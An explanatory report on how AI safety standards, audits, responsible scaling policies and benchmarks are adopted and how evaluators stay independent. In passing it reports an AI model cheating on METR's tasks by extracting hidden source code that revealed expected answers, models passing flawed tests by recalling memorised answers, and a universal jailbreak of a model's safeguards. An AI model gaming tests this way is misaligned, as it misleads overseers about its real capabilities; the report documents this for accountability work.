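# How AI safety standards are adopted and how the bodies that set and apply them stay independent

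## What AI safety standards are and who sets and applies them

AI safety standards are documented methods, requirements and reporting rules for finding out whether an AI system is dangerous and what its maker should do about it. Researchers, companies, governments and technical committees write them. No single authority is in charge, and the companies that train the most advanced models ("developers") take part in almost every stage of setting and applying them.

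Anthropic's release of its Claude Opus 5.5 model on 22 September 2026 is a fair example of how this works. The model came with a system card, the document in which a developer sets out its safety tests of a new model. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic concluded, among other things, that the model was far from able to replace its research staff, and that internal measures showed no sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI. A model that reached that point would be a concern because it might help produce still more capable models faster than anyone could check them. Anthropic added that external testing had produced findings consistent with its own. How far that should reassure a reader depends on which test Anthropic means, who wrote it, who ran it and who paid for it.

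Anthropic judged the model against its own Responsible Scaling Policy, so it both set the standard and decided whether the model met it. METR, a nonprofit research group that measures how much work AI models can do unaided, did the outside testing on this point. METR (2026) describes its evaluation as preliminary and unpaid. METR could send requests to the model for ten business days and gave it five tasks, one of them adapted from a public AI research contest. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR said it did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies and did not assess the model's alignment, which roughly means whether the model pursues the aims its makers intended.

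So "consistent with" is a weaker claim than it may seem, because METR examined a related but different question in limited time and left Anthropic to decide whether the model had crossed Anthropic's threshold. These limits are not evidence that the conclusion is wrong, and it may well be right.

### What the words mean

A standard is a documented method, requirement or reporting rule that several parties agree to follow, or that someone holds them to. A policy that binds only one company, such as Anthropic's, is not a standard on its own. A method that most parties use is a de facto standard, even if no one has approved it.

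An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. A benchmark is a narrower test, with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, that people use to compare models. Changing the scoring rule can greatly change the result even when the tasks stay the same, as happened in June 2026 when METR ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its own suite of software tasks. The suite measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) found that the model cheated at a higher rate than any public model it had tested in the same set-up, for instance by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) gives a time horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's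 usual rule, and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. If the cheating attempts are excluded, the estimate is 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400. METR considered none of these estimates robust.

An audit is an outside check of a developer's claims and practices against stated criteria, so it covers more than testing one model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) distinguish evaluation, which is measuring or analysing any property of a model or of the organisation that runs it, from verification, which is confirming whether a particular claim is true, such as a stated figure for the computing power used in training. They want auditors to interview staff and read governance records as well as test models, and they judged that such full audits did not yet exist as of December 2025. By their definitions, METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5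 but did not verify that Anthropic had kept to its policy. Auditors also need criteria before they begin, but Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026) that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit entails.

The terms certification and accreditation come from older industries. Two international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, define both in *Conformity assessment* (2020), a shared vocabulary for testing and inspection. It defines certification as a formal statement by a third party that a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. If the provider makes such a statement about its own product, it is called a declaration. Accreditation is a formal statement that the certifier or auditor is competent, impartial and consistent.

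ISO/IEC also classify checks by who carries them out. The provider carries out a first-party check itself. A second-party check comes from someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a corporate customer or a government buyer, and a third-party check comes from someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. Under a note to these definitions, a check by an outside body, such as a consultant, still counts as first-party if that body acts on the provider's behalf and under its control. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that at a workshop, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI described the company's outside work as a network of recruited testers who probe models for new risks, assessments by specialists such as government institutes, and independent research that the company funds or joins. Although all of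 this involves outsiders, whether it is third-party work depends on how much control OpenAI kept.

Developers still make the decisive judgements themselves. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November and quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that OpenAI determined that its model GPT-6.2 Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI released the model with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. Developers' judgements of their own models are not necessarily lenient. Mowshowitz, who does not expect those safeguards to be enough if it mattered most, gave OpenAI credit for admitting the self-improvement result.

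### Writing, applying, accrediting and enforcing

Somebody has to write a standard, apply it, accredit those who apply it, and enforce the result. Brundage and colleagues describe how financial auditing divides this work between private firms, which examine the accounts, and public authorities, which set and enforce the rules. They also describe the dedicated board that the United States added to oversee auditors after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron.

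Writing an AI safety standard involves several jobs. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) uses fairness as an example. If a law requires an AI system to be fair, someone must define fairness in a standard, set a procedure for checking it and build a tool to measure it before anyone can certify the system. The paper assigns law to governments, standards and procedures to standards organisations, tools to academia, researchers and industry, and certification to developers and auditors. People in or near the industry therefore do more of the work as it gets closer to measurement.

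Five kinds of body do most of it:

- Formal committees, such as those of ISO and IEC or the European one that drafts standards for the EU's AI Act, write standards through national delegations and fixed procedures.
- Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models and develop methods, and ten members now work together in a network that the UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, dates to November 2024.
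- Research evaluators, such as METR and Transluce, invent tests and run them on models that developers let them use.
- Industry coalitions try to settle common practice, among developers in the case of the Frontier Model Forum and among evaluators in the case of the AI Evaluator Forum.
- Commercial auditors, including accounting firms, security testers and product-safety companies, check clients for a fee.

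Accreditation seems to be the least developed of the four roles. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still recommending that the field set up an accreditation programme. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents a workshop on the qualifications and independence these evaluators should have.

Conflicts of interest arise when one body holds several roles. At a workshop that Stanford HAI reported on, Rumman Chowdhury, head of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, complained that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Even an honest developer in that position can end up writing a test that its model will pass. An auditor that sells other services to its client has a similar conflict. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites Arthur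 Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it and ignored signs of fraud. Brundage and colleagues draw a related lesson from the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, where excessive self-certification let commercial pressure override safety. Accreditation has the same problem if auditors accredit one another, because a careless firm's colleagues would be responsible for striking it off.

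Letting the same people write and run a test can still be useful. METR built the task suite on which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, so it was well placed to see that the resulting figure of 11 hours meant little. A contractor following someone else's checklist might have reported that figure without questioning it. It is much harder to defend letting a company apply a standard to its own product and also decide what follows from the result.

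When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, AISI, a government institute, could test the model but had no enforcement power, and the decision to release it was OpenAI's. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI tested the model's safeguards and needed six hours of expert effort to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that bypasses all of them. OpenAI said that it had dealt with the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. AISI could not properly test that version, and OpenAI was not obliged to act on AISI's findings. Transformer allowed that the model might have been safe to release.

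### Five parts of independence

ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from the control or authority of another person or organisation, and use a separate term, impartiality, for objectivity about the outcome. By that definition, an evaluator can be independent of a developer and still have strong reasons to please it. Most concerns about AI evaluators are about this kind of influence rather than control, so a broader definition is more useful here. A body is independent if its judgement is free from the influence of those with a stake in the result, and if outsiders can verify this. Independence in this sense has five parts (money, people, the choice of who judges whom, access, and control of publication), and a body can do well on one and badly on another.

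Money is the most obvious threat to an assessor's independence. Koivula and Tlaie worry about assessors who rely on a single client or hold equity in the company they assess. Making the fee independent of the findings helps, but Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor may still suspect that the next contract depends on what they find. METR's agreement with Anthropic is unpaid, which removes the fee but leaves the question of who funds METR. Bak-Coleman, a hostile critic of the field, objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) that many evaluators have close ties to the AI industry through their donors and former jobs.

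The prospect of a future job can compromise an evaluator's independence, as can a past job. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, imagines an evaluator who receives a lucrative job offer from the company during the test. Friendship with the company's staff can have the same effect. Some developers now propose embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside the company alongside its staff, and the legal scholar Lilian Edwards told Krywko that this was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Capture means that a body with a public purpose regularly serves the parties it ought to constrain. Political and ideological convictions can also bias judgement. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats disclosure and recusal as workable remedies for financial conflicts, but describes political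 and ideological conflicts as harder to identify and contain.

A company that chooses its own auditor can look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues report that this freedom has caused recurring problems in other industries, and they would like standard terms of engagement to limit it. Developers also choose who assesses them, though less visibly, when they decide which evaluators get to see a model before release.

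An evaluator's access includes access to the model, documents, staff, computing power and time. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authority over a test's design from authority over the infrastructure it runs on. It examined twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by the network of government institutes, and found that evaluators with authority over only the design were never more than partly independent. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. None of the published records the paper relied on shows Kenya running a model, though Kenya may have done more than they show. Companies may also be tempted to limit access, because an evaluator who sees little will find few problems.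 *Key Institutional Considerations* proposes that evaluators be free to report insufficient evidence as a finding, so that a company cannot pass by withholding information.

Access to sensitive information can limit an evaluator's freedom to publish, as METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows. OpenAI let METR see sensitive information, including the model's raw chain of thought, which is the working a model writes out before it answers. METR said that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its post because of that sensitivity. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, calls for embedded evaluators to keep full editorial control. METR was not embedded at OpenAI or Anthropic in these two cases, but neither agreement would clearly meet that condition.

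### Why adoption and independence conflict

Developers know more about their models than anyone else. They own the systems that evaluators need to test, and they decide whether to adopt a standard unless a law compels them to. If a standards body excludes developers, it has to write its tests without seeing the systems properly, and the companies may ignore what it produces. If it works closely with them, it comes to depend on them for access, expertise and sometimes money, and outsiders may doubt its results even when they are sound. Brundage and colleagues write that readers face the same problem, because a company's statements draw on inside knowledge but lack credibility, while outsiders may have no conflicts of interest but lack the access to say much about risk.

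AI developers currently have more power than the evaluators who test their models. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) described "a lopsided power dynamic" between the two, just as six large technology companies signed a White House document with a voluntary promise to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

An industry can still found a body that outsiders come to trust. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865 and killed one person, more than twenty entrepreneurs set up an association to inspect boilers. It grew into the first TÜV, part of what is now a worldwide system of safety inspection, and Koivula and Tlaie offer it as a model for AI. But the association also insured boilers, so it presumably stood to lose money if a boiler it had approved exploded.

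## How one method travelled from a research note into law

An AI developer can decide in advance which capabilities would make a model too dangerous for its existing safeguards. It can then test each new model for them and promise stronger safeguards, or a halt, if it finds them. METR, then known as ARC Evals, was discussing this idea with several other parties in 2023 and called such a policy a responsible scaling policy. By March 2026, twelve companies had adopted one or something similar. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes these policies as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

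The first company policy, Anthropic's, took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published its research note, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Many readers took Anthropic's policy as a promise to stop if safety work fell behind, and PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the key passage. In May 2024, sixteen companies made a similar promise at a summit in Seoul, archived in AGORA's collection of AI policy documents as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The European Commission published a more detailed version in July 2025 as part of a code of practice, available in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. California and New York followed with laws (SB 53 and the RAISE Act). In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause from the third version of its *Responsible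 Scaling Policy* (2026) and gave its reasons in an announcement the same day (Anthropic, 2026).

| Step | Operative wording | What changed | Who made the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's proposal, September 2023 | Is the developer "prepared to pause further capability improvements until protective measures are sufficiently improved"? | Starting point. It also asks for thresholds, safeguards, tests and a way for others to check compliance. | METR, which credits Paul Christiano with much of the content and Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter with help on framing |
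| Anthropic's first policy, September 2023, as PC Gamer quotes it | Anthropic must "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it cannot comply with its safety procedures | Kept the pause. Added numbered safety levels but left the higher ones largely undefined. | Anthropic |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024, in AGORA's copy | In the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" | Kept thresholds and the refusal to proceed. Added a deadline for publication. Weakened outside checking. | Sixteen companies, with the UK and South Korean governments |
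| EU code, July 2025, in Future of Life Institute's copy | Proceed only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable" | Added measurable tiers, a safety margin and reports to a regulator. Kept the company's freedom to set the acceptable level. | Nine independent experts working for the European Commission |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act, in Anthropic's summary | Developers must "create and publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks" | Made the published framework a legal duty. The summary mentions no duty to pause. | Legislators in California and New York |
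| Anthropic's rewrite, February 2026 | On its stronger recommendations: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" | Dropped the pledge to pause. Kept existing safeguards. Added regular risk reports and public goals. | Anthropic, with Karnofsky leading the work |

### The proposal and the first company policies

METR wanted a developer's policy to specify which test results would show that it is unsafe to go on, and which safeguards must be in place by then. It also wanted the policy to explain how the developer will catch warning signs early, whether the developer will pause if the safeguards are not ready, and how others can tell whether it is keeping its word.

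One of METR's two worked examples was biological weapons. If a model could walk a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols, its developer would need a reliable way to stop users from getting that help, and without one should not deploy the model, even inside the company. The developer would also need enough security to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Without that security, it should protect the weights as well as it can and build no further models of that kind until its security improves. The other example, which METR was itself studying, was autonomous replication and adaptation, meaning a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles.

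METR hoped the conditional form would appeal to people who disagreed about the danger. Those who feared catastrophe would get a halt if tests found dangerous capabilities, and those who thought it too early to worry could keep building until then. This arrangement works only if the tests are accurate. METR said at the time that nobody could be sure of building tests that catch early warning signs without constant false alarms, and this turned out to be one of the main difficulties.

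METR also allowed for an exception in which a developer might, in some scenarios, carry on if it considered its rivals' progress unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted other ways of preventing it. The developer would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic's first policy had a narrower exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. According to Williams and Freund, the second version, of October 2024, broadened this to cover any rival that was passing, or about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The pledge to pause was therefore never unconditional, but the exception was in a footnote and many people missed it.

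Anthropic organised its own policy around AI Safety Levels, each a set of safeguards that a model would need once it passed a given threshold. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. This was roughly what METR had hoped for. It wanted more than one developer to adopt a reasonably strong policy, so that outside criticism could lead to better policies and regulation could eventually borrow from tested practice. In October 2023 METR edited its note to stress that such policies were no substitute for regulation, because readers had worried that it implied otherwise.

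### The Seoul commitments

The signatories at Seoul included OpenAI, Google, Meta, South Korea's Naver and China's Zhipu. They agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable", and to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. In setting the thresholds, they were to consider input from trusted actors, including each company's home government "as appropriate".

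The commitments kept the promise to stop, which was the hardest part of the original idea, but were weaker on verification. METR had asked how a company would let others confirm that it was keeping its promises and let third parties criticise them. In AGORA's text, the companies agree to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing risks and adherence to the framework, so a company could comply by saying that none do. The companies could also change their approach later if they said so publicly and gave reasons.

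More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Companies seem to have been slower to carry out the commitments than to sign them. If Williams and Freund are right that only twelve companies had similar frameworks by March 2026, at least four of the original sixteen did not, although their standard for "similar" may be stricter than the summit's.

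### The EU code

The EU's AI Act obliges providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks specific to those models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one voluntary way to meet that obligation. Much of it restates the 2023 idea more precisely. A signatory writes a framework that divides each main risk into tiers, defined by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond what the current model has reached. The signatory describes the safeguards each tier will need and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far.

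The code adds a safety margin, partly because tests may fail to bring out everything a model can do. If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, improve its safeguards and assess the risk again. The measure requiring this has no exception for companies whose rivals are reckless. The company must also give the EU's AI Office, the regulator for these models, an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of confirming it.

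The company still decides how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sees the requirement to fix the criteria beforehand as an important protection, because it prevents a company from relaxing them just before a release. But I expect that protection to be only partial, because the code allows companies to update their frameworks. A company could presumably loosen a tier between models, though it would have to log the change, explain it and send the new version to the AI Office.

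A company that follows the code does not necessarily comply with the Act either, as Samwald and colleagues state. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that giving providers so much discretion could weaken the constraints on them. The experts who drafted the safety chapter called it the best framework of its kind in the world, but they also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. A regulator with few technical experts would struggle to challenge a company's reasons for calling a risk acceptable.

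In August 2025, two years after proposing the original idea, METR released a free template to help companies write frameworks that follow the EU code. METR in turn based the template mainly on the code, and only secondarily on its own study of what existing policies had in common (METR, 2025).

### California and New York

SB 53 and the RAISE Act turned part of a voluntary practice into a legal duty. Anthropic describes both as requiring developers to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund write that SB 53 also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. Neither account mentions a duty to stop training or withhold a model when safeguards fall short. If both accounts are complete on this point, the states adopted the documentation requirements of the 2023 proposal but let companies decide whether to pause.

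Company policies plausibly shaped these laws, but the evidence is thin. Anthropic, which has an interest in making the claim, says that the principles behind the policies "helped to inform" early AI policy. Williams and Freund make a similar claim but do not trace the influence through the drafting of either law. One early sign of contact is that METR's note of September 2023 cited a California state senator's press release that discussed responsible scaling.

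The idea has also reached forums that include Chinese companies. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) is a report for the World Internet Conference. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, it calls for dangerous-capability tests before deployment, with thresholds set in advance. Its contributors included people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. The report does not bind these companies, and it states that it does not represent the position of any institution or country.

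### How Anthropic withdrew its pledge

By Anthropic's own account, its policy changed what the company built. To meet its third safety level, Anthropic developed filters that block content related to chemical and biological weapons, and it put the level's safeguards into effect in May 2025. It did so as a precaution, without being certain that its models had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic had meanwhile been loosening other parts of the policy. In October 2024 it replaced the threshold for autonomous replication, one of METR's two original examples, with a "checkpoint" that would only prompt further testing and preparation. It also extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. Anthropic (2026) says in its log of revisions that the longer interval would avoid rushed work. In May 2025, the same month the new safeguards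 took effect, the company removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its security had to withstand. The 2024 version also made the policy stricter by adding a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research.

The rewrite of February 2026 went much further. Earlier versions had described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic replaced this with two lists, one of measures it would take whatever its rivals did and one of more ambitious measures for the whole industry. Security strong enough to stop theft by state-level attackers moved to the second list. Anthropic still undertook to delay a highly capable model if it had a significant lead, or if all the relevant competitors had strong safeguards and it had not yet matched them. Williams and Freund point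 out that this reverses the default. Anthropic used to promise strong safeguards and reserve the right to lower them if competitors did not keep up, whereas it now promises less and will do more if competitors do or if it is clearly ahead.

Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards that later thresholds would require. A fear of falling behind competitors underlay all three reasons. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions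 to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The timing of the rewrite deserves some suspicion. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February, Anthropic said that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder. Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing aims of its own. The rewrite removed that threshold and kept only a higher one, for a model that doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic seems to have used this higher threshold in September 2026, when it found "no sustained doubling" for Claude Opus 5.5. But the difficulty with Opus 4.6 cannot be the whole explanation for the change, because Karnofsky writes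 in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had been pushing for it for about a year.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but later changed their minds. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought the old policy gave it a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would have such serious consequences. They preferred an open retreat to a promise that Anthropic would not keep, and they valued the new risk reports, which also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. They worried most that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would copy the retreat without the added transparency.

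Their case for honesty is persuasive, but the old pledge was useful even if Anthropic was unlikely to honour it. Breaking it would have embarrassed the company and drawn attention from the public and perhaps from regulators. If Anthropic instead publishes a report that acknowledges high risk and justifies going ahead, it will probably attract less attention. The episode also shows a general weakness of voluntary thresholds, since the company they constrain can move them. Anthropic can change its policy without the agreement of any regulator or outside evaluator. Its chief executive and its responsible scaling officer propose changes, and its board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body within Anthropic's own governance.

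Later revisions have not restored the pledge. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it could pause whenever it saw fit, but did not commit to doing so. Anthropic also let the trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 and still listed its recommendations for the industry separately.

The rewrite did not undo what others had adopted. SB 53 still requires a framework, and a company that relies on the EU code still commits to proceed only if the risk is acceptable. Anthropic now handles its legal duties in a separate compliance document.

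### Why each adopter moved

Anthropic wanted its policy to make staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model. It also hoped to start a "race to the top", in which companies would compete to look responsible. Such a race requires someone to reward companies for good policies and punish them for bad ones. Some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments and complained after it rewrote the policy in 2026, which suggests that the policy had earned it some goodwill.

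It is harder to say how much Anthropic's example influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They followed soon after, but METR had been consulting several parties, and the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, had spoken publicly about responsible scaling before METR published its note. They may have been responding to the same pressures as Anthropic.

Alongside the companies' promises at Seoul, 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Companies can want common rules too, since a safeguard loses them less business if every competitor must also adopt it. Anthropic essentially argued in 2026 that it could not afford the stronger measures without such rules.

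The prospect of regulation gave companies another reason to adopt a framework. METR had presented voluntary policies as practice for regulation, and a company with a working framework would have less to change when the rules arrived. In the EU, the legal obligation came first, and the code sets out how companies can show they are meeting it.

There is less evidence of liability's influence. Under the EU code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, presumably because companies might otherwise not report incidents. Anthropic says it keeps legal compliance separate from its voluntary policy so that the policy can stay focused on catastrophic risks. This may also make it safer to set ambitious goals, because missing a goal in a voluntary document is less likely to break the law.

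### STREAM, a narrower proposal

McCaslin and colleagues (2025) asked much less of developers in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. Their standard covers only how a company reports its tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. It has 28 criteria in six categories, with examples of good reporting, and leaves the company free to decide what to do about the results. McCaslin and colleagues wanted outsiders to have enough information to judge whether a test was any good. They intended the standard both as a checklist for developers and as a tool for assessing reports already published.

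*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) soon put STREAM to the second use, comparing three developers' reports from spring 2025 with its criteria. All three reports predate STREAM, so the comparison cannot show whether the standard changed anyone's behaviour. It does show that outsiders can apply a reporting standard without a company's permission, because they need only the published report. There is no comparable evidence of the first use, in which a developer adopts STREAM as its own checklist.

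### How far one case generalises

Publishing a framework became a requirement in state law, while the promise to pause, which demands more of companies, survives mainly in voluntary texts. But being undemanding cannot be enough to get a standard adopted, because STREAM calls only for better reporting and has no visible record of adoption by developers. Responsible scaling policies also had a leading company committed from the first week, a summit with a deadline and governments looking for something to regulate. STREAM had none of these at its launch, though it came out two years later and could still be used in the reports that the EU code requires.

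The case is also a poor guide to the odds of success. It is worth tracing because the idea became law, and proposals that companies ignored leave much less of a record. Many of the people who explain its success helped to bring it about. Karnofsky, for example, helped METR frame the idea in 2023 and led Anthropic's retreat from part of it in 2026. Their accounts are good evidence of what they intended, but cannot establish that California or New York would have legislated differently without their involvement.

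## Benchmarks that became standards through use

A benchmark can become a standard without a summit, a law or a pledge. Researchers publish a set of tasks and the code that scores them. A developer launching a model reports its score, and rivals report theirs, partly because leaving out a familiar score looks like an admission of a poor result. Journalists and buyers then use the scores to compare models, and people who had no part in designing the test come to rely on it. Our World in Data, for example, republishes scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

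Once a benchmark has become a standard through use, the organisation that maintains it is acting as a standards body. It decides who may see the tasks, which models can enter, how to score them, when to correct mistakes and when to retire the test. It can make these decisions alone, or in a private contract with one of the companies it ranks, whereas a formal committee would follow fixed procedures.

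### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench (2023) gives a model the description of a real software problem from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code from before the problem was fixed. The model writes a fix without seeing the tests used to evaluate it. The fix must pass all the tests, including those that fail on the old code and those that check that the fix hasn't broken anything else.

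According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), some of the tests in the original SWE-bench rejected correct fixes. OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 problems, three to each problem, and in August 2024 published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon routinely reported their scores on it when they released new models. The benchmark also had some bearing on safety, because OpenAI tracks this kind of coding ability under its Preparedness Framework, which sets its "High" and "Critical" thresholds.

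In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test was at fault. It took the 138 problems that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. One test accepted a fix only if it included a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description had left out, such as fixes for two further bugs.

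The 59.4% error rate applies only to the problems OpenAI examined, all of which were hard for a model. OpenAI found faults in about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. If all of these are impossible to solve, no model could legitimately score much above 84%, and the leading models were already close to that.

Some models still passed unfair tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled release notes that named a parameter the tests required. The problems and their fixes are public, so they can easily end up in training data. When OpenAI had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. The two faults made each other worse, because a model could most easily pass an unfair test by remembering the answer.

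OpenAI stopped reporting the score and asked other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, in which it had found less contamination. Because OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, it has an interest in when the field abandons one, and its word alone should not settle the matter. But it published examples that others can check, including some from its own models, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch AI runs only the 484 of 500 problems that it could validate on its own systems, so its scores and a developer's may not cover the same problems.

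### FrontierMath

Epoch AI kept most of the FrontierMath problems secret to guard against contamination. Our World in Data notes that only 12 are public. But OpenAI could see most of the others.

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without naming OpenAI as the benchmark's sponsor, because its contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose the sponsorship. OpenAI gave permission before it announced its o3 model, which set a record on the benchmark. Epoch AI then named OpenAI in its paper but did not explain what OpenAI owned or could see until early 2025, after contributors and researchers had raised concerns. It did so in a statement, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

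OpenAI commissioned and owned the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark. It had the problems and solutions for all but 50, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the result, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems and solutions to anyone else. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about these terms. Epoch AI acknowledged that the contract would have let it tell them an AI company was sponsoring the work.

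Epoch AI was still finalising the set of 50 when it published its statement, so it could not have used that set to check o3's score by the time of the announcement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, the two organisations had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the material. Neither account gives evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders could not confirm that it was kept. A developer can also benefit from a test without training on it, for instance by using it to choose between versions of a model, and rival developers had no opportunity to use this material that way.

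Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly without being asked. Its *Support us* page now lists every donation of $70,000 or more, with dates and amounts. Our World in Data notes that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and that its models are among those tested. These disclosures are useful, but a list of funders would not have revealed the more serious problem that one competitor owned the questions and had most of the answers.

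### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena has no fixed tasks. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The operators, who have called themselves LMArena and more recently Arena, turn these votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each model a skill level, β, and sets the chance that model A beats model B at

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

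The ratings are reliable only if the votes behind each one are an unbiased sample. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that the operators' rules violated this condition because a developer could test many variants in private and publish only the best score. They analysed 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. They also collected match-ups from the site in early 2025 to identify models that developers were testing under false names. Meta had 27 such models before its Llama 4 release and Google had 10, while academic laboratories had none.

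Every rating includes some luck, because it comes from a limited number of votes. A developer that enters N variants and keeps the highest rating is partly selecting for luck, so its published score will on average be too high even if all the variants are equally good. In symbols, with β̂ for a measured skill level,

E[max(β̂_1, …, β̂_N)] > E[β̂_k]

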